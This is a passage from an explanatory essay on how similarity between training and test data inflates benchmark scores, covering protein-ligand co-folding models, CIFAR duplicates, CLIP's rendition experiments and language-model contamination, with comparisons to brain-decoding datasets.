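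All four models did worse as similarity fell. Walters, in *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, describes the decline as almost linear. Most co-folding studies report success rates of 80–90%, but Walters notes that the results fall noticeably short of this once similarity drops below 80. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that in the least similar group (0–20), AlphaFold3 succeeded on 28.9% of ligands and Protenix on 21.1%.

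A single average would not show this decline and would depend on the mix of test cases. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of systems with a similarity below 50 and 75% of those above 50. In PoseBusters, a popular benchmark, 87% of the systems are above 50, so the model would score about 70%. If only half were above 50, the same model would score 57.5%.

The plot can also show whether a better score means better generalisation. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, was trained on more than 25,000 additional structures. Škrinjar and colleagues tested it on systems released after its training data ended. More of these systems had a close match in Boltz-2's training data than in Boltz-1's, but Boltz-2 did not seem to do better than Boltz-1 at a given level of similarity. The average score over these systems could have risen simply because more of them resembled the training data.

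Splitting the training and test data by date did not prevent the problem. About 75% of the test ligands had a similarity above 50, because researchers often publish new structures that closely resemble old ones. A cutoff based on the protein's sequence would also have missed many matches, since proteins with quite different sequences can have the same pocket and hold a ligand the same way. NSD's standard split has a similar weakness because it separates only individual photographs.

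A graded plot needs many unusual test cases. The version of *Runs N' Poses* hosted on Polaris has 477 systems in its most similar group and only 76 in its least similar. With about 90 ligands, a success rate of 29% has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the ranking of models in the hardest group is uncertain.

### Are unfamiliar cases simply harder?

Models could be less accurate on complexes unlike their training data because those complexes are harder for any method to predict. The same explanation is possible in brain decoding. Škrinjar and colleagues tested it for protein-ligand complexes with a physics-based program that fits a ligand into a protein. When they gave the program the protein's true shape and the location of the pocket, it did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data. Fitting the ligand was therefore no harder in the unfamiliar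 complexes, which makes the models' training data a more likely cause of their lower accuracy.

They also built a baseline that copied the ligand's position from the most similar training system and then adjusted it to fit. For familiar systems, this baseline performed nearly as well as AlphaFold3, especially when success was judged only by the ligand's position. The comparison was idealised, because they used the true answer to choose which training system to copy. They also kept the best of 25 attempts for both methods.

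A blind prediction challenge on coronavirus proteins gave a similar result. According to *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility*, several co-folding entries succeeded more than 80% of the time, but a later baseline that relied on known ligand positions reached about 70%. Without that baseline, readers might have greatly overestimated what the models added.

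Another way to detect memorisation is to change the input so that the answer from the training data no longer makes sense. Walters describes an experiment in which Masters and colleagues removed a protein's binding site by replacing all the amino acids next to the ligand with glycine, the smallest amino acid. AlphaFold3 still put the ligand in nearly the same place. In one protein, the ligand's distance from its original position rose only from 0.4 to 0.7 ångströms. The experiment covered just three proteins and an early version of the model. For a brain decoder, the nearest equivalent is the swapped-scan control described earlier.

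The kind of similarity that matters depends on the task. In Runs N' Poses, the models usually found the right pocket but misplaced the ligand. *MIRAGE* (2026), which is unrelated to the brain decoder of that name, examined predictions of how strongly a ligand binds. Accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was familiar, and similarity between ligands made no significant difference.

Agreement among repeated predictions can be a better guide to a prediction's accuracy than similarity to the training data. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) measured how closely 25 predictions for the same system agreed. Given one success and one failure, this measure ranked the success higher about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for a standard confidence score from the models. It also did better than three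 measures of similarity to the training data. Researchers could try the same with several pictures generated from one brain scan, but agreement could mislead them, because a collapsed translator might produce the same wrong animal every time.

Accuracy on unfamiliar test cases can also improve. Isomorphic Labs (2026), which released AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, reported that its newer system, IsoDDE, more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy in the least similar group. A single average would have made that improvement look much smaller, because most of the test cases are familiar ones.

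### Why near-duplicates often matter less than expected

Researchers use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny pictures, to test image classifiers rather than generative models, but these datasets show how much duplicates can add to a score. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had duplicates, nearly all of them in the training set. Most duplicates were the same photograph with changes such as a shift in colour or position.

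One network misclassified 26.1% of all CIFAR-100 test images but only 2.9% of those with duplicates in the training set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicated test images with new ones, the average error of six networks rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and only two networks swapped places on CIFAR-10.

The effect was small because most test images had no duplicate. If a share *f* of the test images are duplicates, and a network's error rate is *e*<sub>d</sub> on those and *e*<sub>c</sub> on the rest, the duplicates lower its overall error by

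*f* × (*e*<sub>c</sub> − *e*<sub>d</sub>)

which can never be more than *f*. In MOSAIC, the merged brain dataset described earlier, the similarity filter found close training matches for 622 items, about 3.4% of the test set. Getting all of those right through memorisation could add at most 3.4 points to an accuracy score. Category overlap has no such low limit, because it can affect almost every test image.

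Large training sets do not necessarily make duplicates more important. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) tested a model pretrained on about 300 million images and found that removing near-duplicates from the test sets barely changed the model's results.

### Removing close matches from CLIP's training data

CLIP is unusually good at recognising objects in sketches and paintings, but its training data came from the web and included many such images. Its accuracy on them is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that it can handle unfamiliar kinds of image. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first plotted accuracy against the similarity between test and training images, much as Škrinjar and colleagues later did for proteins. CLIP classified about 35% of test sketches correctly when the training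 set contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

To test whether the close matches were responsible, they then removed every web image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training photograph was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. When they retrained CLIP from scratch, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. In a similar test on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

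After retraining, CLIP kept 89% of its original accuracy on sketches and 95% on ImageNet-R. The team would have expected about 14% on the sketches, based on how models trained only on ImageNet usually perform. The retraining showed that accuracy depended on close matches much less than the plot had suggested. A plot of brain-decoding accuracy against similarity could also mislead researchers if they don't change the training set as well.

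The same group reached a less favourable conclusion a year later. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier filter had left at least 11 million renditions in the training data. For example, a sketch of a cat could have stayed in the training data while CLIP was tested on sketches of dogs. They built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, then trained one version of CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all photographs and another on a random sample of the same size. The table shows accuracy on test sets that the team had also cleaned.

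| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

When trained without renditions, CLIP kept only 45% of its accuracy on them, although it did slightly better on photographs. The drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photographs did not close the gap. Still, its 17.8% accuracy is well above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, so CLIP generalised to some extent.

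Removing close matches can therefore leave a high score intact even when the score depends heavily on familiar kinds of image. If removing near-duplicates hardly changed a brain decoder's NSD scores, that would not answer the critics' objection about shared categories. The experiments that removed all animals from a decoder's training data are closer to the 2024 test, and they also caused large drops in performance.

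Training on more varied images can help a model handle a kind of image it never saw in training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compared CLIP models trained almost entirely on natural images with others trained on several kinds of image, always leaving out the kind used for testing. The models with more varied training did better. This supports showing people drawings and patterns as well as photographs in the scanner, though a brain dataset can include far fewer images than CLIP's training data.

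### Rewriting questions for language models

Benchmark questions for language models often appear online and can end up in training data. Researchers can test for memorisation by rewording questions without changing the knowledge they require. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with 100 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Across six models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points when the questions referred to things indirectly, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics.

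Rewriting a question can also make it harder for someone who has never seen it, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. The same study checked 513 MMLU questions for signs of leakage and flagged 13.8%. It estimated that contamination had raised accuracy by only 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area.

Comparing models is one way to separate the two causes. Suppose one model drops from 80% to 68% on the rewritten questions, while a model that could not have seen the originals drops from 70% to 64%. If the rewriting made the questions equally harder for both, it explains six points of the first model's drop, and memorisation could explain the other six. In practice, researchers seldom know which models have seen a question. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) therefore compares the original and paraphrased versions of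 each question across many models, and looks for questions where the original wording gives an unusual advantage. In its results, contamination raised scores but seldom changed which models ranked highest.

Larger drops occur in coding. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of 89 programming tasks but only 62.5% of modified versions, a difference of 13.3 points. The study also looked for direct signs of leakage. Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed four vocal ranges that a hidden test checked but the task instructions did not mention, though it might have known these from music textbooks. The evidence from base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, is stronger. Some reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

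Researchers could do the equivalent of rewriting a question for a brain decoder by photographing a familiar subject in a new arrangement, such as a giraffe lying down beside a red car, and scanning people as they look at the photo. A typical giraffe picture would no longer be a good match, even though the category would be the same.

The stable rankings in CIFAR and the language benchmarks suggest that NSD may still rank decoders correctly for photographs like those in COCO, even if overlap inflates the decoders' scores. The ranking may not hold on other kinds of tests, as MindEye2's results on imagined shapes showed.
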